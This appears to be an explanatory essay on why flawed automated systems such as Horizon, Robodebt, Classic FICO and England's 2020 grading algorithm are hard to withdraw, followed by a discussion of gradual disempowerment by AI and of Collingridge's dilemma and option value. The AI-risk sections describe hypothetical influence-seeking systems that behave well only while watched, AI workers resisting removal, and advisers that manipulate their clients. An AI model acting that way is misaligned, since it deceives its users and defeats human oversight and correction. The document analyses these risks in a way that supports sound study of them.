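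In late 2026 lenders still can't use FICO 10T for these loans. The reform was meant to replace Classic FICO, but so far it has only added a competing score. Lenders can still use Classic FICO, and FHFA expects to retire it but has not said when.

Both new models were ready in 2022, so the delay had little to do with writing software. Lenders and investors knew from years of experience how Classic FICO scores related to the risk of default, but they had no such experience with the new scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac therefore published VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of past loans in 2024, so that others could check how well the scores would have worked. They needed an agreement with FICO before they could do the same for FICO 10T. That took until December 2025, according to Fannie Mae (2026), and the scores came out the following July.

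The companies also had to change their guides for lenders, their eligibility rules and the program that assesses loan applications. In September 2026 they adjusted their fees so that the two scores would be priced consistently. To keep the change manageable, FHFA put off a related reform that would have let lenders use credit reports from two agencies instead of three.

The harm from the delay is hard to estimate because the agency says the newer models are more accurate, but its page doesn't include a figure for the improvement. Classic FICO is outdated but still works, and caution makes sense when one error could affect a large part of the mortgage market. Liebowitz and Margolis would probably call this second-degree path dependence, in which a reasonable choice later turns out not to be the best.

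Any harm was also nearly invisible. A tenant who has paid her rent on time for ten years may be refused a mortgage because the old model doesn't count rent payments. She can't know that a different model would have scored her higher, so she sees nothing to complain about.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, a system that recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much money the branch should hold. Many of the Post Office's more than 11,500 branches are run by subpostmasters, who are self-employed and had to make good any losses. If a branch had less than Horizon calculated, the Post Office treated the difference as money the subpostmaster owed or had stolen. Horizon's victims knew that something was wrong, but in practice the Post Office relied on Horizon to determine whether any money was missing.

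Bugs in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it wasn't. According to Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*, the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams found that the Post Office prosecuted about 1,000 people between 2000 and 2013. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

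A change in the law helped it to do so. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose". Its repeal took effect in 2000, and courts returned to an older presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

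Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* traces the repeal of the requirement to prove that a computer was working properly to two mistaken beliefs, that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them. The Post Office had argued for the repeal when the Law Commission consulted on it. It then prosecuted subpostmasters without having to prove that its Horizon computer system worked.

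To overturn the presumption, a subpostmaster would have had to prove a fault that did not show on her screen, in a system she couldn't inspect, and the Post Office did not disclose the bugs it knew about. Each conviction probably made the next one easier by adding to the cases in which a court had accepted Horizon's figures.

*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Ten years later, in a lawsuit brought by a group led by Alan Bates, a court found that Horizon was unreliable. The Court of Appeal began to overturn convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed most of the rest at once. The act had quashed 611 convictions by the time of a parliamentary committee's report, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

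The presumption remained in place after the convictions were overturned. The UK government asked for views on changing it in January 2025, but also warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow down cases, including rape cases that rely on phone messages. The Solicitors Journal was still calling for reform after the first volume of the inquiry's report appeared that July.

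### Why the Post Office still uses Horizon

By 2024, courts and Parliament had discredited Horizon's old figures, but the Post Office still could not run its branches without the system. *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), a legal notice, gives the Post Office's reasons for renewing its contract with the supplier, Fujitsu, without inviting competitors.

According to the notice, Horizon combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail. Its code uses outdated versions of programming languages, and its parts are so closely joined that changing any of them is difficult. Other systems on the market would need a lot of adaptation. Changing supplier would mean moving the data, passing on know-how and paying for two systems at once. These are exit costs that the Post Office has yet to pay, though it calls some of them "sunk costs",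 which means money already spent.

The Post Office had a reason to stress the difficulty of changing supplier, because the law allowed it to skip a competition only if a change was impractical. But its attempts to leave Fujitsu suggest that it was not exaggerating much. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reports that it tried to build a replacement in-house and gave up in 2025. The original contract dates from July 1999, and an earlier extension, which ran to March 2024, had to add terms for handing the work to a new supplier and for access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property.

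Spending on Horizon shows how a series of modest decisions can keep a system in place. The latest extension costs £41 million for the year to March 2027. To show that this was within the legal limit of half the contract's original value, the Post Office calculated it as about 4.8 per cent of the original £846.7 million. The contract's total value, allowing for inflation and earlier changes, has reached £2.479 billion, almost three times the original. To a manager who looks at one year at a time, another extension looks cheap at £41 million, against £410 million before tax for the two contracts to replace Horizon. The comparison is unfair because the larger sum also pays for years of service.

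In 2026 the Post Office hired Accenture to take over running Horizon and build part of its successor, and the American company OneView Commerce to supply the new tills. Knowledge, ways of working and key people will have to move to Accenture along with the code, according to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*. The new tills will arrive in phases, and nothing will change immediately in the branches. One of the smaller suppliers, Escher, also provided software for the original Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*.

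Responsibility for the scandal is still unsettled. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that the remaining five volumes of his report were some months away, partly because he must first give everyone he criticises a chance to reply. By May, police had questioned 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute to compensation but had paid nothing when the parliamentary committee reported. Redress schemes had paid claimants £1.731 billion by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

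### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also billed people for money they did not owe, but the government could stop it without replacing anything. The welfare agency began piloting it in early 2015. The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Where the two differed without explanation, it often calculated a debt by *income averaging*.

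Averaging spreads a year's income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her annual income is 26,000 dollars, or an average of 1,000 a fortnight. Averaging makes it look as if she hid 1,000 dollars a fortnight while she was out of work. To clear herself, she might need payslips from several years earlier.

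The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, describes how officials set aside concerns about the scheme's legality before the cabinet adopted it as a budget measure. The commission's head, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology", in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) puts the amount collected at more than $750 million, from 381,000 people.

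*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it going for almost three more years. Oversight agencies held several inquiries, and a tribunal that reviews government decisions repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling dealt with one person's debt, so Services Australia, the agency that ran the scheme, could accept the loss and keep sending letters to everybody else. The agency also changed the scheme several times and lists four names for it.

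In November 2019 the Australian government stopped using income averaging as the sole basis for a debt. The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful at about the same time, and the scheme ended in 2020, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

The practical difficulty of ending Robodebt explains little of this delay. The scheme pursued past payments, so ending it did not interrupt anyone's current benefits, and no one had to build a new system first. But the government had launched it to save billions of dollars, and once ministers had counted on those savings, stopping meant finding the money elsewhere. Each month of delay added to the amount the government would have to return. In a 2020 settlement it agreed to repay 751 million dollars plus 112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*.

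### England's grading algorithm

The British government took four days to withdraw the algorithm that graded A-levels, the exams that most English universities use to choose students. The pandemic had forced schools to cancel the summer exams of 2020, so teachers sent in a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, expected the teachers' grades to be too generous, so it used an algorithm to make the results similar to those of earlier years.

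For most classes, the algorithm relied on teachers' ranking of pupils and on the school's past results, which it adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. Suppose the adjusted results for a class of 20 were 10 per cent A, 30 per cent B, 40 per cent C and 20 per cent D. The top two pupils would get an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. The third pupil would get a B even if her teacher was sure she deserved an A. In very small classes, where past results were a poor guide, the teachers' grades counted instead. This helped private schools, which had more such classes.

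Pupils got their results on 13 August, two days after Scotland had abandoned a similar method. About two in five grades were lower than the ones teachers had given. Pupils protested and lawyers prepared challenges. On 17 August the government and Ofqual announced that pupils would receive their teacher's grade unless the algorithm's was higher.

They could do this so quickly because the teachers' grades were already on file. But the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and universities had to find places for thousands of extra students. As a group, the teachers' grades were almost certainly too high, so the withdrawal replaced one kind of error with another. The people harmed by the new error, such as the next year's applicants competing for fewer places, were harder to identify than pupils whose original grades had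 been wrong.

Redden and Grant wrote in *Learning from cancelled systems* that the episode exposed concerns about bias in algorithms well beyond education. By then, Joanna Redden and her colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, were collecting examples of other systems that public bodies had given up.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 occasions when public bodies cancelled or paused an automated decision system, a program that helps or replaces a human decision-maker. The cases come from Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, and the systems' uses included detecting crime, spotting fraud and deciding whether child protection services should act (Carnegie UK, 2022).

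Public bodies gave up some of these systems because they did not achieve what they were meant to, and others because they caused serious harm. Others met strong opposition from community groups, journalists or people who went to court, according to the lab's summary, which Whittaker and Taylor reprint. These reasons can overlap, as they did with Robodebt, which harmed people, attracted bad publicity and lost in court.

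The study is good evidence that governments can reverse a handover of decisions to machines, and that they have done so in many places. It does not establish how often they do, because nobody has a reliable count of the systems in use. The 61 cancellations or pauses would be about 30 per cent of the total if those public bodies had used 200 such systems, but 0.6 per cent if they had used 10,000. Some of the paused systems may also have started up again.

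The way researchers find cancelled systems also affects the reasons they identify for cancellation. A lawsuit or newspaper investigation leaves a public record, while a council that quietly lets a licence expire may leave none. Protest may therefore play a smaller part in cancellations overall than it does in the 61 cases.

### What made withdrawal possible

The four cases differ in how much people had to rebuild and in who could order a change. The last column in the table measures time from the first major public challenge, which for Classic FICO is the 2018 law.

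| System | Who relied on it | What showed that it was wrong or outdated | What removal required | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO | Lenders, mortgage buyers, investors | Newer models with better predictions | Scores for past loans, new rules and software | Over 8 years, unfinished |
| Horizon | Post Office branches, prosecutors, courts | Press reports from 2009, a court in 2019 | A new system and Fujitsu's know-how | 17 years, unfinished |
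| Robodebt | The welfare agency, the federal budget | Public criticism in 2016, tribunals, a court in 2019 | A decision to stop, repayments | About 3 years |
| A-level algorithm | Schools, universities, pupils | Pupils' comparison with their teachers' grades | A ministerial decision, more university places | 4 days |

Visible victims mattered most when there were many at once. A-level pupils all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their friends'. Subpostmasters faced their shortfalls one at a time, in separate branches, and many believed they were the only ones. But visibility alone did not achieve much, since the public had known about some of the subpostmasters for ten years before the court case ended.

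Whether an alternative still existed made a larger difference. The government could use the teachers' grades instead, and Australia's welfare agency could go back to asking for evidence before it claimed a debt. The Post Office had no other way to run thousands of tills. The mortgage companies have a good alternative to Classic FICO, but it is another score, so a program will still rate borrowers after their reform.

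Explaining a system's withdrawal by its short use is partly circular, since any system withdrawn early will have had a short life. A fairer comparison uses each system's age when its problems became public. The grading algorithm had only just produced its first results, Robodebt was less than two years old, Horizon was ten, and Classic FICO had been in use for decades. Hughes's theory would predict this order. But the youngest system also had the best alternative, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of age from that of the available alternatives.

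All four systems eventually came before an authority with the power to act, but what it could achieve depended on what alternatives were available. Ministers could replace one set of grades with another over a weekend. A British court could find Horizon unreliable, and Parliament could quash the convictions, but neither could produce a new accounting system. Congress ordered a process for approving new credit scores, and the regulator then spent years preparing lenders, investors and a rival supplier.

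The power to overturn individual decisions was much weaker than authority over the whole system. When Australians appealed to the tribunal, an independent person looked at the facts and could overturn the result, as a right to human review is supposed to ensure. Many of them won, but the agency kept using the same calculation on people who had not appealed.

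## Whether society could lose influence through many small handovers

Robodebt ended because judges, journalists and ministers were outside the program and could act against it. If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, this outside correction could weaken as courts, companies, newspapers and governments hand more of their own work to AI, even if nobody plans it and no machine rebels.

### Christiano's slow failure

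In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to begin with the gap between what people want and what they can measure than with a powerful machine taking everyone by surprise. For example, police can count reported crimes more easily than actual ones, and an investor can check her wealth on paper more easily than her real control over resources. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it makes most progress on goals that can be scored quickly and clearly. If the benefits office trained its program to reduce complaints, the program might learn to make better decisions, or it might learn to send letters too confusing for applicants to answer.

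People would notice such failures at first and respond with better measures and rules against abuse. But Christiano thought that correcting the machines would eventually become too complex for unaided people, who would give that job to other machines that also learned from a score. He doubted there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a time and the early symptoms would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

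In the darker second half of his post, Christiano suggested that training might also produce systems that seek influence. These systems would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence, so tests of behaviour might not expose them. During a war or a natural disaster, many automated systems might then fail together, when people depended on them too heavily to recover. He offered both halves as a picture of what could happen if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators intend.

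Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence even if every AI system follows its instructions, because the companies and states giving the instructions would have less and less reason to serve people.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but for reasons that could disappear. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a stronger but less visible influence because the institutions need their work, money and cooperation, and so can't neglect them too badly for too long.

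In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies sell coffee because people want it and have wages to pay for it. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and even a dictator has to find people to staff the secret police. Ideas also depend on people, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them.

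For states, the main evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need less from their citizens and often give them less say. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also complicate the argument, because they do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. So votes can protect people whose work nobody needs, at least while most other voters still have jobs.

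### How competition could make people unnecessary

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could prevent this by learning to do nearly all mental work, including any new work that appears. Wages would then no longer be the main way people get money.

Managers who thought it unwise to hand decisions to AI might still feel forced to do so. Suppose two rival firms each earn 10 a year while people review their AI's decisions. A firm that drops the review works faster and takes customers from its rival, so it earns 13 and the rival earns 5. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, and uncaught mistakes reduce their earnings to 7 each. Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more without the review, 13 instead of 10 or 7 instead of 5. Both therefore drop it and earn 7, although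 both would have earned 10 if they had kept it.

Other pressures also encourage handovers to AI. Employers pay taxes on human workers and have to follow labour law, while few such taxes and rules apply to AI. People may also stop training for careers they expect AI to take over, and firms may stop paying for the training. Human skills could then disappear before AI is good enough to replace them. States that depend on human soldiers and planners may fear falling behind states that don't.

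*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario whose early stages look like success. A financial firm's AI out-trades its human competitors, and politicians with AI advisers win elections. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, and the share price collapses because the AI's strategy was better.

People could also grow richer while losing influence. Suppose they spend 70 units in an economy of 100. If the economy grows to 1,000 and their spending doubles to 140, they can buy twice as much, but their share falls from 70 to 14 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford necessities, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

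Whether the relative kind would be a disaster depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody becomes poorer, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards its own ends. 80,000 Hours notes that some people may disagree, and that a few versions could look like a utopia in which benevolent AI systems manage society expertly.

### When one institution cannot correct another

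If wages disappeared, governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens now fund the government, which gives it a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. If the government funded them instead, it could ignore its critics without losing their taxes, and it could threaten their income.

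Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a state that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct control over the state would, in their view, leave it more exposed to whatever a culture shaped by AI led those voters to believe. They point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its profits to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

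But many governments did eventually tax cigarettes heavily and ban tobacco advertising, and smoking fell. This correction took decades and depended on doctors, officials and judges whose work and income did not come from tobacco. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore relies heavily on AI reaching all of these institutions at about the same time. Courts and universities could still push back if they stayed largely human while companies automated.

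The last premise is that the loss might be irreversible. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined a world that had handed its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to remove them, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world would want them to stay. The lack of an alternative resembles the exit costs that kept the Post Office tied to Horizon, on a much larger scale. But Horizon did not resist removal. An AI workforce that did would need aims of its own, which Kulveit and colleagues do not assume.

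No society has been through such a transition, so estimates of its likelihood are guesses. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem could be very important but gives no probability.

### Models that learn from people who learn from models

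*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how culture in particular could get stuck. A language model learns opinions from what people write and which answers they prefer. It repeats those opinions to its users, and its developers then train the next version on what the users write. Users who treat the model as an independent source may mistake their own views, repeated back to them, for confirmation. Here a belief, rather than a technology, is locked in when it has become dominant and contrary evidence no longer shifts it.

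In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making observations of her own, which contain random errors. She also hears the AI's estimate and gives its evidence a weight of λ₂ (lambda), where 1 would mean trusting it as much as her own. The AI combines everybody's estimates, giving each a weight of λ₁. With *n* people, beliefs lock in when

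n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people, both weights are 0.2, and the AI holds one unit of evidence. Each person adds 0.2 units to her own evidence, which makes 20 units in total. The AI then counts a fifth of those 20 as new support, so its one unit becomes 4. After another exchange it is 16, although nobody has observed anything new. If both weights were 0.05, the unit would come back as only 0.25 and would keep shrinking with each exchange.

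When the echo grows, it soon outweighs anything people observe later. In the example with weights of 0.2, the first three rounds of observations account for more than 80 per cent of the weight in the group's final belief, however many rounds follow. That belief is slightly wrong, yet everyone keeps growing more certain of it.

Qiu and colleagues describe this as convergence on a false belief, but the theorem shows only that the final belief will not be exactly true. In the example, that belief still draws on 100 people's observations and would typically miss the truth by less than a tenth of one person's usual error. The feedback does serious damage if the early observations share a mistake that later ones would have corrected, or if the truth changes after the group has stopped learning.

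The model also assumes that people do not know how much of the AI's estimate came from them. If they knew, they could discount the estimate properly. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion both work against lock-in, but they leave open whether these would be enough to prevent it.

They also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. Another copy, acting as an expert authority, combined these opinions into one view and presented it to the 100, which then updated their own. On all four questions, the opinions converged near one extreme.

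This is weak support for the equations. Every participant was the same language model, following instructions about how far to trust the authority, and no new facts arrived from outside. Under the equations, a group with balanced opinions would also settle somewhere in the middle, but in one run the average started near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended around 0.9. That shift probably has more to do with how the model summarises and rewrites opinions than with participants counting evidence twice.

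Data from real users gave mixed results. Qiu and colleagues examined nearly 838,000 conversations that about 167,000 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The more suggestive finding is that, on the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. That would fit the hypothesis if the newer versions had learned from more recent human writing. Qiu and colleagues then looked at the most active 1 per cent of users, allowing for differences between individuals. All six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure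 was not.

Something else may have changed on the same dates, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Variety of concepts is also an imperfect measure of variety of opinion. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate will mention many of the same concepts, so a population could discuss fewer subjects and still disagree about them as much as before.

### Whether people would let it happen

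Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out how society would react. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenario, he writes, people become relatively static onlookers. Yet new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

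Jedlička expects similar conflict over AI, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people it has displaced. He also expects outcomes to differ by place, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly. He therefore doubts that a single process would disempower people everywhere. Fear of advanced AI could also change events before the technology arrives, an effect he calls a *social singularity*. Calls to slow AI development may be an early sign of it.

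Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues give resistance little space. They mostly argue that AI surveillance and automated police could stop protests before they had any effect. But people can resist without succeeding, and Jedlička describes the direct effects of the machine-breaking as often short-lived. Christiano had already allowed for popular movements demanding reform and for states that slow the change, but he thought the movements would be badly directed and the states would fall behind economically and militarily.

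Differences between countries therefore help only if the more cautious ones can compete with the others. Kulveit and colleagues fear that they couldn't, and that the strongest economies might be where people had the least influence. Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed, and he accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

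People might also notice the problem and still not act. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments devote their money and experts to visible crises until they can no longer deal with slow, hidden ones. In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from the simulation's equations, not from data about real governments, so they can't be used to predict when this might happen.

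### Advisers for owners and voters

When companies and governments are run by AI, every shareholder and voter could have an AI adviser that reads the contracts, follows the legislation and warns them when something threatens their interests. If AI systems follow their users' instructions, as Kulveit and colleagues suppose, such advisers should be possible. 80,000 Hours lists a version of this argument among the reasons to think the problem may not be pressing.

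Christiano answered that investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into believing that they were influencing the world. This requires advisers to deceive their clients, which could happen even if AI systems follow instructions, because a company might instruct its product to flatter. But an honest adviser would be worth paying for, so this answer is not enough on its own.

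Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not secure power in a period of rapid growth. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because the landowners held the old source of wealth, while people who own shares in AI companies hold the new one. The landowners also lost power to other people, so their decline shows that power can move between groups of owners, but it doesn't show that people can lose power altogether.

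Competition is a harder problem for the hopeful view. In the earlier example, honest advisers would tell the owners of both firms that they could earn 13 instead of 10 by dropping human review. The owners could understand where this would lead and still drop the review, because neither can afford to be the only one that keeps it. To keep it, they would need an enforceable agreement or a law that binds them both.

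AI might help people negotiate and monitor agreements like this. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest better tools for collective bargaining and AI delegates that could represent people's interests. The dispute is then mostly about whether people would reach such agreements while companies and governments still needed something from them.

### Slow adoption and how to measure handover

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there will be plenty of time, because AI will take decades to spread through the economy. Organisations change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings, the flow of work and the training of staff, which took about forty years.

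Narayanan and Kapoor also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. In the example of the two rival firms, if customers left a firm whose AI made serious mistakes, dropping the review might earn it 8 instead of 13, and neither firm would want to drop it first. The more realistic figure probably varies by industry, since airline passengers notice a crash but a bank's customers may never learn that its program refused them unfairly.

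Gradual disempowerment does not depend on fast adoption, and extra time helps only if people use it. Robodebt, for example, continued through almost three years of heavy public criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, gradual risks such as concentrated power and the decline of democracy matter far more than a sudden catastrophe.

Adoption surveys are a poor guide to how far handover has gone. The US Census Bureau asks American firms whether they use AI. A bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot can answer yes, and so can an insurer that lets AI settle claims. The survey can't show how many decisions AI makes, or whether staff could resume making them. If it covered the hypothetical benefits office, the office would have answered yes both in the first year, when the program only displayed a score, and in the sixth, when the program decided alone.

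Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. These measure how much AI does, but an owner may leave thousands of decisions to AI and still be able to reverse them, if her staff can recognise a bad result and do the work themselves. Their proposal to track how well democratic processes still influence outcomes comes closer to measuring whether people have lost influence. It resembles the auditor's test of the benefits office, in which she changed a fact that ought to matter and checked whether the decision changed too. A researcher could look at cases in which voters elected a government with different policies, or shareholders voted for a new strategy, and see whether spending and services followed.

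## When to decide under uncertainty

If researchers found that elections no longer changed what a government did, they would have strong evidence that people had lost influence, but people might by then be unable to regain it. Those who want society to choose early which decisions to hand to machines often cite this risk. But early on, people also know the least about what a technology will do.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

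David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, set out this problem, the *control dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early years, people can change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996).

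Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later the harm was obvious, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing those technologies too.

The dilemma assumes that a new technology's effects appear only as it spreads and becomes part of economic and social life. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes this as typical. Robodebt did not follow this pattern, and it shows that early knowledge is of little use if the people who have it can't or won't act on it. Officials had heard doubts about the scheme's legality before the cabinet adopted it, when dropping the idea would have caused almost no disruption.

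Collingridge also proposed a remedy. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that nobody can prove a decision right in advance, so he advised people to plan for being wrong and did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite him but rarely engage with his argument beyond the dilemma.

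Under uncertainty, Collingridge favored decisions that are *corrigible*, or easy to correct. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and correcting it costs little. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control, or to keeping future options open. If nobody knows what correcting a mistake would cost, he advised choosing the option with the lowest fixed costs, because less money is lost if it fails.

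He was especially wary of large projects that take years to build and need specialised equipment. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. Such projects can be cheaper per unit when they work, but they are slow to change if something goes wrong.

Collingridge also described a trap he called the *hedging circle*. When energy planners fear a shortage, they forecast high demand and build large power stations. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, so the forecast comes true and seems to justify the next station. The hypothetical benefits office could fall into the same trap if its manager left vacancies unfilled because she expected the program to do the work.

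Croy objects that keeping the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can know early on how much to spend on it. In 1908 no one could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution, because no one knew there would be pollution to monitor. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial. And when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible approach may be worth the risk. Croy concludes that Collingridge's advice can't work without some of the prediction that Collingridge had ruled out.

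Genus and Stirling explain Collingridge's partial answer, which is that people can learn to avoid big mistakes by studying similar past decisions, even when they know little about the new technology. A benefits office could learn a lot from Robodebt before buying anything, but it would still need some way to weigh the drawbacks of flexibility against the benefits.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered decisions like whether to build on a wilderness. Nobody knows how much people will value the land in future, and building on it can't be undone. Leaving the land alone therefore has an extra value, because the owner can still build if she later learns that few people care about it.

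*Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD uses the narrower term *quasi-option value* for the gain from information that arrives during a delay, and notes that it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn. Quasi-option value does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even an owner who cares only about the average result should count it. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an irreversible activity to some degree, which need not mean forbidding it.

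Suppose the benefits office is deciding whether to adopt its program, and looks ten years ahead. There is a 70 per cent chance that the program is good, in which case the office and its applicants gain 10 units a year. If it is bad, they lose 15 units a year. For simplicity, gains and losses count the same whichever year they occur in.

| Plan | If the program is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
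| Commit now, with no way out | +100 | −150 | 25 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then commit | +90 | −135 | 22.5 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | +90 | 0 | 63 |
| Adopt now, and leave after a year if it is bad | +100 | −35 | 59.5 |

If a year's delay would reveal whether the program is good, waiting is worth 63, because the office would lose only a year of gains from a good program and would avoid a bad one altogether. A manager who ignored the chance to learn would compare only the first two rows and commit at once, since 25 is more than 22.5. The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and without it, 63 − 22.5 = 40.5.

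The last row assumes that the office can drop the program after a year at a cost of 20. A bad program then costs 15 for the year plus 20 to remove, and the average result is 59.5. That is slightly worse than waiting, but more than twice as good as committing without the option to drop it.

Whether the office should adopt the program now or wait depends on the exit cost. Waiting means giving up a year of gains if the program is good, an expected loss of 7. Adopting now means a year of losses plus the exit cost if the program is bad, an expected loss of 0.3 × (15 + exit cost). These are equal when the exit cost is about 8.3, so the office should adopt now if the exit cost is lower than that and wait if it is higher.

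### When only use can teach

Waiting helps only if the office learns something from it. People can study a wilderness without building on it, but caseworkers may discover a program's faults only by using it on real applicants. If so, an office that waits a year learns nothing. It then adopts the program, drops it if it proves bad, and ends up with 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 35, or 52.5 on average. Adopting now is still worth 59.5, so it becomes better than waiting, even though the program and the exit cost are unchanged.

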